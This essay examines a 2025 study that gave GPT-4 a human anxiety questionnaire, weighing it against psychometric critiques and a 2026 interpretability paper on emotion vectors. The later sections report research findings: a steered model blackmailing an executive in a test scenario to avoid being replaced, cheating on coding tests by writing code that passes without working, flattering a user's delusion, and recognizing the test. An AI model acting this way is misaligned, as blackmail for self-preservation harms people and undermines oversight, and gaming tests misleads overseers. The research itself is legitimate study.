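The 2025 paper proposes managing the "emotional states" of models. Within weeks of publication, Ben-Zion was telling interviewers that users' emotions mattered more. On Marketplace, he described the talk about chatbots' emotions as "half-joking" and said his real worry was vulnerable users. He wanted chatbots to undergo the kind of testing medicines do before people rely on them.

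That same month he made a similar point on another public radio program, The World. The summary of the segment, *Chatbots playing therapist could show signs of anxiety*, mentions his concern for people at their most vulnerable. Its statement that ChatGPT "can act like it's anxious" is one of the better short descriptions of the finding, because it describes the output without implying a feeling.

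In July 2025, Nature published Ben-Zion's one-page commentary *Why we need safeguards for emotionally responsive AI*. He wrote that people react to small emotional cues even when they know the cues are artificial. For example, human study participants show measurable physiological responses to videos of computer-generated avatars expressing sadness or fear.

He explained the same tendency in an interview with the Israeli business site CTech, *No one knows what's going on between me and my ChatGPT*. Users will say that they are talking to an algorithm, yet they thank it for good work and get angry when it fails. "We humanize it because it speaks and behaves like a human", he said. The model's anxiety does not come up in the interview, and he did not repeat his earlier proposal to calm the model. He warned instead about chatbots that tell people what they want to hear, reinforce delusions or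 depressive thoughts, and keep users talking for as long as possible. As remedies he suggested regulation, human supervision, and chatbots that end a conversation about suicide and refer the person to a professional.

His explanation of why people humanize chatbots also applies to his own paper, whose title encourages the habit by attributing "state anxiety" to language models. He partly conceded this to Science Friday, saying, "Maybe it was a bit controversial to talk about 'anxiety' of an LLM". He added that the important thing was the emotion that the models induce in us. But he did not concede that the word was wrong, so Carr's objection stands.

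The change of emphasis makes sense, because a chatbot can harm a vulnerable person whether or not it has any internal state. But it makes the 2025 study less relevant, because a STAI-s total doesn't measure whether a chatbot flatters people or feeds their delusions.

### Does the score measure anxiety?

A test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is named after in the population that takes it. Lin cites a strict definition, under which the trait has to exist in whoever takes the test and changes in the trait have to cause changes in the score. The 2025 study showed that changing the text changes the score, but not that it does so by changing the model's anxiety. There are independent reasons to think that changes in anxiety change the scores of people, but Lin points out that human anxiety presupposes an experience of time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and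 that nobody has established these in current language models.

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died. Test designers choose items and scoring rules by studying how a particular group of people answers, so a score has its usual meaning only where the same answer patterns hold.

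This is something researchers can check. In the simplest version, a person's answer to one item is

X = α + λξ + ε

where ξ is the hidden trait, λ (the "loading") is how strongly the answer reflects that trait, α is a constant and ε is noise. If the loadings differ between people and language models, the same answer does not carry the same information about both.

Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard personality test 100 times and looked at the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to reflect open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a human sample and 0.25 in GPT-4. Squaring the loadings shows that the trait explained about 36% of the variation in people's answers and 6% in GPT-4's. The item is therefore a very weak measure of GPT-4's "open-mindedness", if GPT-4 has any.

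The example has weaknesses. Sühr and colleagues treated 100 runs of one model as a population, which they admit is disputable, and they had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 never varied its answers to them. They also tested personality rather than a momentary state, though they name anxiety as a trait that may be meaningless for language models. Still, Ben-Zion and colleagues report no comparable check on the STAI-s, and 55 completed questionnaires from one model at temperature 0 would have been a weak basis for one.

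Lin uses the output "I am anxious" to illustrate how much evidence different claims need. Researchers who use the sentence as a tool, such as material for an experiment on people, only have to show that it works for that purpose. They have to show more if they treat it as evidence about the model. Even describing the model's behavior in psychological terms requires evidence that the terms fit. Claiming that the model simulates people requires a match with human data that holds when the wording changes, and claiming that it helps explain the human mind requires evidence about the processes inside the model.

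Ben-Zion has made claims of all these kinds. The study supports the claim that trauma narratives change GPT-4's answers, as long as the change is described as "reported anxiety". It does not support the claim that the model mirrors people's reactions, because it had no human comparison group. Ben-Zion also suggested to Fortune that ChatGPT could help researchers understand human psychology, but that would need evidence about internal processes, which the study did not collect.

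Lin also warns that trivial changes in format can reverse a model's answers. The study is less vulnerable to this criticism, because Ben-Zion and colleagues shuffled the answer options and reworded the items, and the 37-point rise is much too large to be a formatting effect. Lin would like researchers to look for patterns that play the role of anxiety in a computer system, such as more frequent hesitation, negative language and expressions of uncertainty. GPT-4 could not show any of these because it could only pick one of four answers.

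### Do the answers predict anything else?

A questionnaire could be useful even if it didn't measure a feeling, as long as it predicted what a model does in ordinary conversations. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight open models from four families, using personal values and the "Big Five" personality traits.

They first gave the models standard questionnaires, two for values and two for personality. Then they took 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies, and calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply. Ratings from 681 people had already linked many of the replies to particular values and traits. This gave each model two profiles, one based on its questionnaire answers and one based on which replies it was likely to produce.

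Song and colleagues compared the profiles with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the traits in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Profiles compared | Values | Personality |
|---|---|---|
| One questionnaire with another | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Longer questionnaire with favored replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Shorter questionnaire with favored replies | 0.28 | 0.11 |

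The questionnaires agreed well with each other but poorly with the replies. People's questionnaire results did predict which replies they identified with, so the poor agreement was not because the replies were unrelated to the traits.

Part of the explanation seems to be that models can detect what a questionnaire item measures. When Song and colleagues rewrote the personality items to make the trait less obvious, the models' answers to items on the same trait became much less consistent. The subject of STAI-s items such as "I am tense" and "I am worried" is at least as obvious as that of the original personality items.

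Their experiment with personas comes closest to the 2025 study. They told seven models to be, for example, an old person or a left-wing person. The models' answers to the longer values questionnaire shifted much as the values of real people in those groups differ, with an average similarity of 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. For the favored replies the average was −0.03, so the resemblance to real people had disappeared. Ben-Zion and colleagues also told GPT-4 to imagine being a human with emotions, and then looked only at its questionnaire answers. A large shift in those answers is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 would have treated a user differently.

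It is not evidence of the opposite, however. Song and colleagues did not study anxiety or upsetting texts, and they scored prepared replies instead of letting the models write freely.

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* gives another reason for caution. Plisiecki and colleagues gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between the models' scores. That dimension partly reflected how readily a model attributes experiences to itself and partly its tendency to give socially desirable answers. Two models with different anxiety scores may therefore differ mainly in how readily they describe themselves as having feelings. This matters more for comparisons between models than for the 2025 study, which compared GPT-4 with itself.

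Sühr, Song and Lin do not cite the 2025 study, so applying their arguments to it is an inference, though a fairly direct one. The arguments count against reading the STAI-s total as an amount of anxiety, and against applying score bands meant for people. Calling 67.8 "high anxiety" assumes that the scale means the same for GPT-4 as for a patient, and Ben-Zion's remark about "almost maximal anxiety levels in humans" depends on the same assumption. The arguments don't count against the change in the answers, which was large, depended on what the texts said, and reappeared in four newer models.

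### Evidence from inside a model

The best evidence that something like emotion can alter a model's behavior came a year after the study, from a different method. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. Schulz and Scheuber had reproduced the rise in STAI-s scores in that model and three others.

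For each of 171 emotions, the team had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling it. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave each emotion a "vector", a pattern of activity that goes with it. The vectors were also active for messages that never named the emotion. When a user wrote that someone was breaking into their apartment and their phone was almost dead, the "afraid" vector was active just before the model began its reply.

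Researchers can also use a vector to change the model's activity as it runs, which they call steering. Adding the vector strengthens the emotion concept, and subtracting it weakens the concept. Sofroniew and colleagues steered a model in a fictional scenario where it is a company's email assistant. The model learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair.

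| Steering | Runs ending in blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The figures come from an earlier version of the model, because the final version recognized the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone. Steering also changed how often the model cheated on programming tasks it could not solve honestly, for instance by writing code that passed the tests without doing the job. It cheated in about 5% of attempts with strong steering away from "desperate" and in about 70% with strong steering toward it.

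Similar effects occur in far smaller models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behavior at every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers).

These experiments support Ben-Zion's general idea better than his own study does. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behavior that are modeled on those of people with an emotion and driven by internal emotion concepts. They stress that this does not imply subjective experience. Emotion concepts can therefore change how a model behaves, and we can accept this without deciding whether the model feels anything.

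The details fit less well with the idea that anxiety worsens a model's behavior and relaxation improves it. Steering the model away from nervousness, which is closer than desperation to what the STAI-s measures, increased blackmail. With this steering, its responses seemed confident and contained few moral reservations. Steering toward either "sad" or "happy" reduced blackmail.

Steering the model toward calm also made it more inclined to give in to users or tell them what they wanted to hear, the danger Ben-Zion described to CTech. Steering toward "loving" did the same. In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters, and the steered model called this a "profound gift". A relaxation text is not the same as steering, but anyone who wants to put calming passages into a therapy chatbot should check whether the passages make it more agreeable to people with delusions.

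The results also raise doubts about assessing a model's state by asking it. When the team steered the model toward "desperate" in the programming tasks, it cheated more, but its written reasoning showed no clear signs of emotion. The team did not give it a questionnaire, so nobody knows whether its STAI-s score would have risen.

Even the word "state" in "state anxiety" is doubtful, because Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting mood in the model's activity. The emotion vectors followed whichever emotion was most relevant to the next few words, and the same vectors represented the emotions of the user, a fictional character and the assistant. A trauma narrative could therefore activate the "afraid" vector because its narrator is afraid. The narrative remains available to the model each time it produces a word, so it can keep influencing the answers without any mood persisting.

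To connect this work to the 2025 study, researchers would need to give one model the trauma narratives and the STAI-s, record its emotion vectors, and test how it then treats a distressed user. If the vectors and the treatment of the user changed along with the STAI-s score, the questionnaire would be a useful warning sign, whatever the change is called.
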